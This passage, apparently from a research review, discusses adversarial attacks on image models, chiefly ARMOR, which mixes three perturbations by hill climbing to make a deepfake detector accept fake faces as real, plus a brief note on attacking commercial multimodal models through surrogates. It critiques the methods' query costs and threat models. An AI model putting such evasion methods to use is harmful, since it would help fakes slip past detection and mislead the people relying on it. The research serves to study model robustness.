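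On an Nvidia RTX 3090, preparing a query took 0.5 seconds with two detectors and 1 second with five. For the larger street images, it took 2.5 seconds with two segmentation models and 5.5 seconds with five.

### Mixing finished perturbations

Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, search over a different kind of mixture. Their victim is a deepfake detector, a classifier with the classes "real" and "fake", and they want it to accept fake faces as real. Language models choose the settings for three existing attacks on two surrogates. One attack spreads small changes over the whole image, one changes a few pixels and one warps the image slightly. The attacker then adds up the finished perturbations:

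$$\delta_{\text{mix}} = w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + w_3\delta_3$$

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Randomised hill climbing looks for the weights with the highest score

$$S(w) = \lambda\, p_v + (1-\lambda)\,\bar p_s - \mu \max(0,\ \tau - \text{SSIM})$$

where $p_v$ is the victim's probability for "real" and $\bar p_s$ is the surrogates' average. SSIM measures how similar the image still looks to the original, and the last term penalises mixtures that fall below the threshold $\tau$.

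In BASES, every change of weights requires a new PGD run on the surrogates. In Lee and colleagues' attack, making a new mixture only requires adding three arrays, which takes almost no computation, but scoring it takes a query to the victim model. They set 500 hill-climbing iterations and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. If each iteration tests one mixture, a single round of mixing takes 500 queries, ten times the total BASES allows. The search is also restricted to combinations of three fixed patterns. Where one pattern raises a colour value by 8 and another lowers it by 8, mixing them equally cancels both changes.

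ARMOR fooled a vision transformer on 39.6% of 710 fake images, compared with 19.6% for the best competing attack. Replacing its coordination with a plain average of the three perturbations cut this to 1.0%. Removing the model that analyses the image also cut success, to 0.6%, so searching for weights was evidently not enough by itself. No test removes only the victim's output from the score, so the paper doesn't isolate the gain from feedback.

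The comparison with rival attacks has a related problem. Lee and colleagues describe an attacker without access to the victim, but ARMOR's score uses the victim's output. The rival query attacks sent their queries to the surrogates, according to the same group's follow-up, *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026). That would explain why Square Attack succeeded on only 0.8% of images. *ARMOR++* lists the victim term as a limitation of ARMOR and drops it, so its search uses only the surrogates' scores.

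In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) attack commercial multimodal models using surrogate weights calculated from the victim's text answers, without searching over weights. When they took the answers from an open model instead and did not query the victim, success rates fell by only four to six percentage points.
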